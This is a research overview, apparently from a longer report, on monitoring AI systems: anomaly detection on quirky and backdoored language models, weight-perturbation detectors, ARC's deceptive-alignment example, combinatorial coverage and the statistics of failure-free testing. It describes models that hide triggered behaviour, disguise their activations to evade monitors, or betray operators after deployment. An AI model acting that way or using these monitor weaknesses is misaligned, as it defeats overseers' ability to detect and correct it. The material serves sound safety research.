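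Mallen and colleagues trained the detector only on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. They took readings from every layer of the model and used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new answer's readings were from those of the training answers. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest quarter of the questions from Alice's answers to equally hard ones. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

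This test was probably too easy, because a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the names, as EleutherAI, the research group that ran it, later noted. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose therefore used sixteen names for each role. The detector learned from four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve. The detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions when the model answered like Alice, and raise an alarm when it answered like Bob.

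The table shows AUROCs for the two models tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using detectors trained only on trusted answers. A dash means that Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was no odd behaviour to detect.

| Task | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
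| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Northern or southern hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Positive or negative review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |

Detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic and close to chance for some other tasks, and no detector was reliable on all of them. The science questions were an unusually hard test, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The city population questions had a similar imbalance, but the detectors did well on them with Mistral and failed with Llama. A developer with only the trusted answers could not have known which of the two results to expect. The "best" columns also overstate performance, because Johnston and colleagues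 knew which answers were Bob's when they compared the detectors. Averaged over all tasks, the best single detector of this kind scored 0.85 with Mistral and 0.76 with Llama.

Detection improved when the detector could also study the whole batch of test answers, without being told which were Bob's. The best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Seeing the batch probably helped because Bob always uses the same faulty rule within a task, so his answers resemble each other. EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. Studying a batch is also too late if the first anomaly causes the harm.

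Using several detectors helped less than one might expect. Detectors that computed scores from the model's activations in different ways tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer correlated less with the activation detectors, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

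It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. One of the better detectors for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.81 where they differ. A detector that responds to the model's method rather than its answer should do about equally well on both, as this one did. But it may have responded only to the Bob-like name in the prompt. Mistral's answers to modular arithmetic questions depended little on the name, yet detectors still separated the two groups of names very well, which suggests that the name was sometimes enough.

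In a separate experiment, EleutherAI used the activation distance to detect adversarial attacks on image classifiers. The AUROC was about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but no better than chance for one designed to resist such attacks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

### Nudging the weights

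Activation detectors can also miss a harmful output because its activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using activations. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, a slight change to those mechanisms should affect both. They make many copies of the model with slightly different weights and check whether a new output gets better and worse in the same copies as trusted outputs do.

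For each copy, with weights $w$, they record the loss $\ell$, which measures how badly the copy reproduces an answer. The trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ come with known answers. For a new input $x$ they use the original model's own answer $\hat{y}$, since that is the behaviour in question. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is the average correlation with the sign reversed, so that a higher score again means a more suspicious case:

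$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here is an example with one trusted image, five copies and invented losses:

| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Correlation with the trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted plane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| New plane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
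| Cat labelled "plane" because of a hidden cue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

The new plane becomes harder to recognise in nearly the same copies as the trusted one, presumably because both depend on something like a wing detector. The losses for the cat are unrelated to those for the trusted plane, so something else probably causes the cat to be labelled "plane".

The method builds on influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of two losses, which record how each loss responds to a small change in each weight. Then the covariance of the losses across the copies is approximately

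$$g^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g',$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the trusted examples curves in each direction, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the copies stray from the original. Some changes to the weights soon spoil the trusted outputs, and others hardly affect them. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour that leaves ordinary performance intact must depend mostly on the second kind of weight change. If the separation were complete, the expression would be exactly zero. In practice the two overlap, so the correlation is low without vanishing.

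They tested the method mainly on models deliberately given a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. For image classifiers, they scored each defence on how well it stopped the hidden behaviour and how little accuracy it lost on ordinary images, with 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for doing nothing. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. However, they chose the thresholds that gave the best scores, which an operator could not do without labelled anomalies. In the hardest setting, the gap was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59.

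The results for a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, were more striking. These are AUROCs:

| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue is a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The cue is a biography that shows the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| The model is built to make its activations look ordinary | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

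On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored about 0.99 with the fixed tag. This is good evidence that some anomalies can be detected even when activations reveal little. But the figures exclude prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, and each of these models had a single hidden behaviour with an obvious effect. Real misbehaviour may differ less from ordinary work.

The method also needs trusted examples in which the model not only gave the right output but produced it by normal means, which is what the developers are trying to establish. Keenan and colleagues report that performance declines gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contains the same hidden cue, so a few bad examples need not make the method useless. They acknowledge that their method needs much more computation than reading activations, and suggest first running an activation monitor with a low threshold,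 then using their method to check the cases it flags. Their method would then never examine anything the monitor passes, so a model with ordinary-looking activations could escape detection.

### The same motive for good and bad conduct

ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection could also expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to maximise paperclips. During training it gives accurate predictions because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that will produce more paperclips.

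The same parts of the model are active in training and during the rebellion, but Christiano hopes that the outputs vary for different reasons. In training, they vary with the model's beliefs about the video, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During the rebellion, they vary with what it wants people to believe. A detector that detected this difference would let the operators shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano accepts that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

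Critics object that the model may behave well and later betray its developers for the same reason, namely that it picks whichever output will gain it the most in the long run. An employee who was honest only because of the auditors has not changed his motives when he steals after they leave. If serving its own goal counts as the model's normal reason for acting, the betrayal counts as normal too. A narrower definition might exclude the betrayal, but it might also exclude harmless behaviour in any new situation. The trusted examples may even include small subversive acts that nobody noticed during training, which would be precedents for the betrayal.

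This also shows a limit of the experiments with hidden cues. Keenan and colleagues' argument holds only if the bad behaviour is largely separate from the mechanisms behind ordinary performance. A model that uses the same general ability to plan both its honest answers and its bad behaviour might not meet that condition.

### A benign surprise

A detector sensitive enough to catch tampering may also reject good behaviour that is merely new. Suppose all the robbers in the training data used drills. A new robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI in charge of the vault sends its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The cameras correctly show that the diamond is safe, but nothing like this ever kept it safe before. It is hard to see what definition of "the usual reason" would include this defence and still exclude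 tampering with the cameras.

Christiano had anticipated this problem, writing that if the training data contain no robberies, the detector may flag a clever defence as readily as sensor tampering. He thinks the method could still be useful, because an AI may be able to do better than humans without using any new mechanism. When the concern is deception, it may also be acceptable to flag every new situation and have people review it.

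The usefulness of this method depends on how often it raises false alarms. Optimists expect them only in outlandish cases, while pessimists suspect that a slightly different type of drill could trigger one. They can't yet settle this by experiment, because nobody has an algorithm that finds a model's reasons and decides whether a new case fits them. Critics worry more about this missing algorithm than about any particular counterexample.

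Developers could avoid the question of what counts as normal by comparing the model with a second one. Suppose they have a slow model they trust, and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. This definition is clear, but the detector has to find these cases without running the slow model.

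Chess shows how difficult that could be. The slow model might search every possible continuation to the end of the game, while the fast one is a neural network that judges the position almost at once. They often choose the same move, but probably nothing inside the network corresponds to the steps of the search. It is therefore unclear how explaining why the two usually agree would help anyone spot the one move the network makes to lose on purpose.

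### Removing half of a plan

Christiano proposes dealing with benign surprises by using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI defends it, both readings are caused by the diamond being safe. If a robber tampers with the sensors, each reading has a separate cause. The detector could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. A new type of defence still leads to the same point, "the diamond is safe", while tampering bypasses it.

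A related proposal relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Suppose an AI plans to lock the door and post a guard. Without the lock, a robber might take the diamond, but the camera and the pressure plate would both show that it was gone. Now suppose the AI plans to let the robber take the diamond and fake both readings. If it fakes only the camera image, the camera shows a diamond while the plate registers nothing. A detector could use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only part of a plan, and flag the plan if any part of it leads to contradictory readings. The nanobot defence might well pass this test.

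The number of combinations to check is one difficulty. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets, though an efficient search might not need to try them all. Other problems are harder to fix:

- The AI could hire people to tamper with both sensors, or build another AI to do it. Removing the step "hire them" prevents all the tampering at once, so the readings stay consistent and the plan passes.
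- The robber may tamper with the sensors too. If an honest AI defends both of them, removing half of its plan leaves one sensor exposed. The readings then contradict each other, and the detector flags the honest plan.

One might deal with the hired helpers by removing parts of the explanation of why the plan works, instead of parts of the plan. That explanation would include the facts that one helper alters the camera and another alters the plate, and a detector could leave out just one of these facts. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity. Nobody knows what the predictor should show if that fact is left out, or whether the sensors would still agree.

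### What ARC now expects

By 2026, ARC listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its research plan. One of its researchers, who was not speaking for the whole organisation, wrote that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many colleagues still believed the method was possible, but ARC had mostly put the work aside to study how models come to perform well.

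*Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay by ARC's executive director, gives reasons for optimism. ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When mathematicians and physicists get a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table, they nearly always find the reason eventually. The director thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, which are far more complicated but not fundamentally different.

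ARC is also betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours by making many small adjustments to a model's weights, and a similar search might find the explanations. ARC's director thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the bets fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

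Good explanations would be useful even without an anomaly detector. They might let developers predict when a model will stop telling the truth, or estimate from its weights how often it will fail in ways too rare to show up in tests. But these reasons for optimism mostly concern finding explanations, and the owners of the vault could have a complete explanation of the nanobot defence and still not know whether to count it as normal.

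In the worst case, cryptographic obfuscation could hide a model's workings from any efficient inspection of its finished weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model could not do this.

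## How many combinations of features must a monitor cover?

An input can be new even when each of its features is ordinary. A vision system may have learned from many night scenes and many rainy ones, but never from a rainy night. A monitor that checks each feature separately will accept the rainy night. To flag it, the monitor needs a record of which features normally occur together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features. Software testers have dealt with this problem for decades. Their experience gives some reason for optimism, though it is unclear how much of it applies to neural networks.

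### Counting combinations

Suppose every input has $k$ features and each feature takes one of $v$ values. A $t$-way combination is a choice of $t$ features with a value for each, such as "night" and "rain" for $t = 2$. There are $\binom{k}{t}$ ways to choose the features and $v^t$ ways to set their values, so the number of combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t} \, v^t.$$

For three yes-or-no features, this gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. For 1,000 yes-or-no features, the numbers are:

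| Features taken together | Ways to choose the features | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 2 million |
| 3 | 166 million | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 41 billion | 660 billion |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

A monitor could use one bit per combination to record whether it occurred in training. It would need about 250 kilobytes for the pairs, 170 megabytes for the triples and 11 petabytes for the six-way combinations. A laptop could store the pairs and triples, but the six-way combinations would need hundreds of large hard disks.

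### How much a set of examples covers

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible $t$-way combinations that appear in a set of examples. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, illustrate it with four tests of a system that has four yes-or-no variables. Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has studied this kind of testing since the 1990s. Here are the four tests, with invented names for the variables:

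| Test | Night | Rain | Wet road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four variables form six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. The tests contain these:

| Pair | Settings that occur | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Night, rain | 00, 01, 10 | 3 |
| Night, wet road | 00, 01, 10 | 3 |
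| Night, pedestrian | 00, 01, 11 | 3 |
| Rain, wet road | 00, 11 | 2 |
| Rain, pedestrian | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 4 |
| Wet road, pedestrian | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 4 |

The pairwise coverage is therefore 19/24, or 0.79. For triples it is only 15/32, or 0.47. Kuhn and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the fraction of variable pairs for which all four settings occur. For the same four tests, this is 2/6, or 0.33.

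The five missing combinations differ in importance. A dry road in the rain hardly ever occurs, and if testers exclude it as impossible, coverage rises to 19/23. A rainy night is both common and dangerous, but the coverage figure gives it the same weight as an empty road at night, which is also missing.

Large test suites can cover combinations of variables well even if nobody planned for it. Kuhn and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 tests that engineers had written to check the normal operation, faults and performance of spacecraft software with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, each possible combination of values occurred in at least one test.

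### A fault that no pair reveals

Full pairwise coverage can still leave a monitor blind. Consider a hall light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs. Write 1 for a switch that is up and for a light that is on. When everything works, the light is on if exactly one switch is up, so the readings for upstairs switch, downstairs switch and light are always one of these:

- Working: 000, 011, 101, 110
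- Faulty: 001, 010, 100, 111

The working states have an even number of ones, and the faulty states have an odd number. In both groups, each reading is 0 as often as it is 1, and each pair of readings is 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. So checking readings singly or in pairs cannot tell a working light from a broken one, although anyone who knows the rule can easily do so by counting the ones.

The Mahalanobis distance is a check of this kind, because it uses only means and covariances. In the working states, each reading has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, and the covariances are zero. The score of any state $x$ is

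$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{(x_i - 1/2)^2}{1/4} = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3,$$

so all eight states get the same score. More data from working lights would not help, since the four working states already cover all 12 pairs.

The example extends to any number of features. Suppose each input has $t+1$ binary features. Familiar inputs have an even number of ones, foreign inputs have an odd number, and all inputs within each group are equally common. However we set any $t$ of the features, one value of the remaining feature makes the number of ones even and the other makes it odd. Every $t$-way combination is therefore equally common among familiar and foreign inputs. A monitor that checks combinations of up to $t$ features misses every anomaly that shows only in combinations of $t+1$.

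For the neuron-range monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, $t$ is 1, and for a Mahalanobis detector it is 2. However, what counts as a pair depends on the features. If a network already computed "the light disagrees with the switches" as a single feature, even a range check would catch the fault. But a network may never learn such a feature, just as the network trained on cats and trucks learned little that would distinguish dogs.

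A nearest-neighbour detector compares whole inputs, so it has no fixed limit on how many features it considers together. With only three readings, it would catch every broken light. But if those readings are among 1,000 random yes-or-no features, a new input typically differs from its nearest neighbour in about 425 features, even with a million training inputs, while a broken light changes only one feature.

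### Airports in California

A light switch is a toy, but researchers have also counted unseen combinations in real images. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets by the combinations that one has and the other lacks. Let $S^t$ be the set of $t$-way combinations in the training data and $T^t$ the set in the data that the system meets later. The share of unseen combinations is

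$$\frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|},$$

where $T^t \setminus S^t$ contains whatever is in $T^t$ but not in $S^t$.

*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) applies this approach to two datasets of satellite images, where a model had to decide whether each image contained an aeroplane. One dataset had 21,151 images from Southern California and the other 10,849 from Northern California. The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature's range into three equal bins, which makes 594 possible pairs of bins from two different features.

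| Training data | Test data | Test pairs never seen in training | Did performance drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | Northern California | 12% | Yes |
| Northern California | Southern California | 2% | No |

The model with twice as many training images did worse in new territory, which makes sense if variety matters more than quantity. This result is encouraging for combinatorial coverage, but it comes from a single pair of datasets, so the match could be a coincidence. Kuhn writes that much more work is needed to understand how the share of unseen combinations relates to accuracy.

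### A cup with its handle inside

Some unfamiliar objects consist entirely of familiar parts. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had an image generator draw objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. Most of the detectors they tried were close to chance on these pictures. The best older method was ViM, which checks whether an image's features lie outside the directions in which familiar features mostly vary. At a false alarm rate of 5%, ViM missed 55% of the pictures (AUROC 0.76) and the energy score missed 94% (AUROC 0.59).

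The paper's own detector, CoOD, scores an object's parts and their arrangement separately. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, and an image-caption network finds those parts in the picture. The first score measures whether each part looks right. For the second, CoOD matches the parts to those in a small store of training images and measures how far they are out of place. CoOD reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the impossible objects but still missed 46% of them. On real photographs of classes with similar parts in different arrangements, its AUROC was 0.75 and it missed 67%, while the best older method missed 75%.

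CoOD avoids most of the counting problem because its designers decided in advance to check one relation, the position of parts. That check would not flag a handle made of ice. CoOD also uses few parts. In a test with photographs of birds, it missed 16% of unfamiliar species with four parts per bird and 21% with twelve, probably because small parts are hard to recognise. The full version processed 1.5 images per second on a server, which is too slow for a car, whereas a simple detector that used the same network processed 89.

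*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents OCO, a method that checks which objects appear together. OCO divides an image into six regions and uses a classifier to find the class each region most resembles. It records every mixture of classes found in the training images, such as four regions of dog and two of cat. A new image can then have the same class in every region, a mixture that occurred in training, or a new mixture.

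In a test with 200 familiar classes, 55% of familiar images had a known mixture, while 68% of far-OOD nature photographs had a new one. A new mixture alone does not reliably show that an image is OOD, because 200 classes and six regions allow about 96 billion mixtures, and each training image contributes at most one. Near-OOD images also had known mixtures more often than far-OOD images, because their parts resemble familiar ones. OCO therefore uses the type of mixture only to decide how to calculate a confidence score.

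The regions do not always correspond to real objects. In one familiar photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, the classifier labelled parts of the background as a slug and a stick insect. OCO still missed fewer near-OOD images than the energy score on the same network, 77% compared with 85% on SSB-hard and 61% compared with 67% on NINCO. Most of the gain may come from the network's training rather than the mixtures. With 200 classes, training the network to separate objects cut the average miss rate from 36% to 31%, and the mixture-based scores cut it further to 28%.

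### Most software failures involve few factors

The huge number of combinations would matter much less if failures depended on only a few features at a time. NIST has collected a good deal of evidence that this is true of ordinary software. Its researchers examined 15 years of medical device recalls and counted how many factors had to coincide to trigger each software failure. For example, a failure that occurs whenever the pressure is below 10 has one factor, and a failure that also requires a volume above 300 has two. Kuhn reports that 65% of the failures had a single factor and 96% had one or two.

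Other kinds of software have slightly more complicated failures. LogiGear Magazine reports that about 40% of failures in a web server involved a single factor and almost 90% involved three or fewer. Kuhn compares ten collections of faults, from browsers, databases, operating systems and other software, and none contains a failure with more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure needs more than $t$ factors, a tester who tries every $t$-way combination will trigger every failure without trying every possible input. NIST also cites several studies in which tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

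Each test covers many combinations at once, so testing every combination of a few features takes fewer tests than there are combinations. A test sets every feature to some value, so if each feature has $v$ possible values, the test covers one of the $v^t$ possible settings of any $t$ features. In a system with 1,000 on/off switches, a single test covers a quarter of the 2 million pairs of switch settings and 1/64 of the 9 × 10¹⁶ six-way combinations.

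A covering array is a list of tests that together contain every $t$-way combination at least once. The four working states of the hall light are a covering array for pairs. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre for information security, gives a larger example with ten on/off parameters. These parameters have 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations, and 13 tests cover all of them, whereas testing every input would take 1,024.

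The savings become enormous as the number of features grows. Suppose we choose $N$ tests at random. Each has a probability of $v^{-t}$ of containing a particular combination, so the expected number of combinations that none of them contains is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t \left(1 - v^{-t}\right)^N.$$

If this number is below 1, some set of $N$ tests must miss nothing, so a covering array of that size exists. Since $\binom{k}{t} v^t$ is at most $(kv)^t$, it is enough to have slightly more than

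$$N = t \, v^t \ln(kv)$$

tests. The number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Solving the exact expression for yes-or-no features gives these sizes:

| Features | Tests for all pairs | Tests for all triples | Tests for all six-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 158 | about 2,500 |
| 1 million | 99 | 313 | about 5,100 |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand only doubles the number of tests. A carefully constructed array can be even smaller. So if the interaction rule held for neural networks, and testers could set the networks' features at will, a few thousand tests would be enough even for a million features.

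### Do neural networks obey the interaction rule?

Some failures of self-driving cars also seem to involve only a few factors. Kuhn quotes reports of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky (two factors). In another case, the sensors missed street signs and even pedestrians because of the tilt of the car, the rain and the direction of the sun (three factors). But he lists whether small numbers of factors also explain the failures of autonomous systems in general as an open research question.

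One reason to doubt that the rule applies to neural networks is that it probably reflects how people write programs. A programmer writes conditions such as "if the pressure is low and the volume is high", and few conditions mention more than a handful of variables. Kuhn roughly reproduces the observed fault curves with a model that starts from the number of variables in such conditions. A neuron instead takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which may number in the thousands.

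For example, suppose a network fails whenever at least 600 of its 1,000 yes-or-no features are on. No combination of six feature values is enough to trigger this failure. A random test turns on about 500 features, and the probability that it turns on 600 or more is about 1 in 7 billion. Running 2,500 random tests would probably cover all 9 × 10¹⁶ six-way combinations but almost certainly miss the failure. A monitor that simply counted active features would catch it easily, so a failure that depends on many features can still be easy to detect. Adversarial attacks are a real example, since they often change thousands of pixels and no small group of those pixels need be responsible.

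The fault data also include only failures that somebody noticed and explained. Heavily used software tends to have more complicated failures than less used software, presumably because users and testers find the simple ones early. Kuhn suggests this explanation in slides published by NASA and notes "More empirical work needed". Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that bugs which are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors than other bugs. Some of those factors are indirect, and a test finds the bug only if they happen to be present at the time. Seven-factor failures may therefore be missing from the data partly because nobody has traced them.

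The original argument has further conditions that many AI systems do not meet. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo claim that testing all small combinations is as good as exhaustive testing only if the software's variables have a small set of discrete values and its behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The second condition excludes most AI agents, because their possible sequences of actions multiply with every step.

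Learned features are continuous, so testers have to divide them into bins. Coarse bins treat quite different images as the same, while fine bins make nearly every new image look unlike any seen before. With three bins per feature, the 12 features of the Californian images have about 670,000 six-way combinations. With ten bins they have 924 million, and the 21,151 images of Southern California could contain at most about 2% of them, since each image contains only 924. Finer bins also remove much of the advantage of covering arrays. With ten bins per feature, any array that covers all six-way combinations needs at least a million tests, because each test covers only one of the $10^6$ settings of any six features.

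### A million features, a hundred at a time

Testers also cannot set learned features directly. They have to find or make an input that produces the values they want, and some combinations may have no such input. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal states represent, often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so there is no single correct number of features, but a dictionary for a large language model may contain millions.

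Only a few of these features are active at once, which undermines the argument from covering arrays. The small test counts assumed that a test could switch on half of all features, so that it would contain a quarter of the pairs in which both are on. Suppose instead that a model has a million features and each input activates 100. An input then contains 4,950 pairs of active features, out of 500 billion. Even if no combination ever came up twice, seeing all of them would take this many inputs:

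| Active features taken together | Possible combinations | Combinations in one input | Inputs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4,950 | 100 million |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 161,700 | 1 trillion |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10³³ | 1.2 billion | 10²⁴ |

Many of these combinations make no sense and will never occur. Others are so rare that even a very long record of use may not contain them. A monitor has no simple way to distinguish the two kinds.

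Nearly complete coverage may not help a monitor much either. With 1,000 balanced yes-or-no features again, a monitor that has recorded 1,000 random inputs will have covered all but one in seven million of the six-way combinations. But each new input contains 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of these combinations, so about 200 million of them will not have occurred before. If the monitor raised an alarm at every unseen combination, it would flag every input. A practical monitor has to ignore most unseen combinations, and to do so safely it needs some information about which ones affect the system's behaviour.

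In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used covering arrays to choose simulated traffic scenes, varying factors such as the colour of the other cars. They note that testers usually add other methods, such as random tests, because a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers. They also searched for scenes in which the car only just failed to avoid a collision. This kind of search is guided towards scenes where the system performs badly, so it does not have to test every combination.

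### Does coverage predict errors?

Incomplete coverage would still be useful if systems with better coverage made fewer errors, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019) that nearly all possible combinations of values inside a network correspond to adversarial inputs rather than natural ones. Trying to cover every combination would therefore mean spending most of the effort on inputs that never occur. In their first experiments, they also found no relationship between the coverage of a set of natural test inputs and how many of them the network misclassified.

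Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, set out to refute this. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors rather than by its pixels: which digit it was, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and where it fell on a 25-cell map made by a separate network. They then compared the pairs of values in the upright and rotated images.

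| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from the upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues rely on the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. But a monitor needs the last column, the share of combinations in the new data that were missing from the training data. That share stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The third column also can't be computed until a whole batch of new images has arrived.

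Unseen pairs were more informative about single images. At a rotation of 45°, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training, and about 18% of those with at least one new pair. Flagging every image with a new pair would still have caught only about a quarter of the errors. A deployed monitor could not flag images this way without changes, because two of the four factors depend on knowing the correct digit. It would have to use the network's own answer, which is often wrong for rotated digits.

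The result also depends heavily on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map, the link between coverage and accuracy disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or its ink. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, likewise say that the success of combinatorial testing depends on how testers model the inputs. So a team needs to know roughly what might go wrong before its coverage figure is very informative. The digit experiment shows that coverage can track errors on natural images, but it does not really address the 2019 critique, which was mainly about coverage of a network's internal neurons.

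In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for a link between feature combinations and classification errors in six small datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They compared the combinations in correctly classified test examples with those in misclassified ones and found a difference in nearly every case, though its size varied a great deal between datasets. They then tried applying metric learning before dividing the features into bins. Metric learning transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. It increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in five and reduced it in three.

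These differences may partly reflect group size. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gives nine correct answers for every error, and the larger group will contain more combinations whatever causes the errors. Cody and Freeman did find larger differences for more accurate classifiers, as we would expect if group size contributed. They also fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test labels, which a monitor would not have. A fairer test would compare groups of equal size and use only information available to the monitor before the right answer is known.

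## What does a long record without failures prove?

Coverage figures are at best an indirect guide to how often a system fails. Testers can measure this directly by running the system many times on inputs like those it will meet. Suppose they run $n$ tests and see no failures. If each test has the same probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

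$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if people use the system a million times a day, the results are still consistent with 300 failures a day.

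| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 2.7 in a billion | 1 a year |

### A billion hours without a crash

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this kind of argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for the most critical functions of an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 computers running in parallel.

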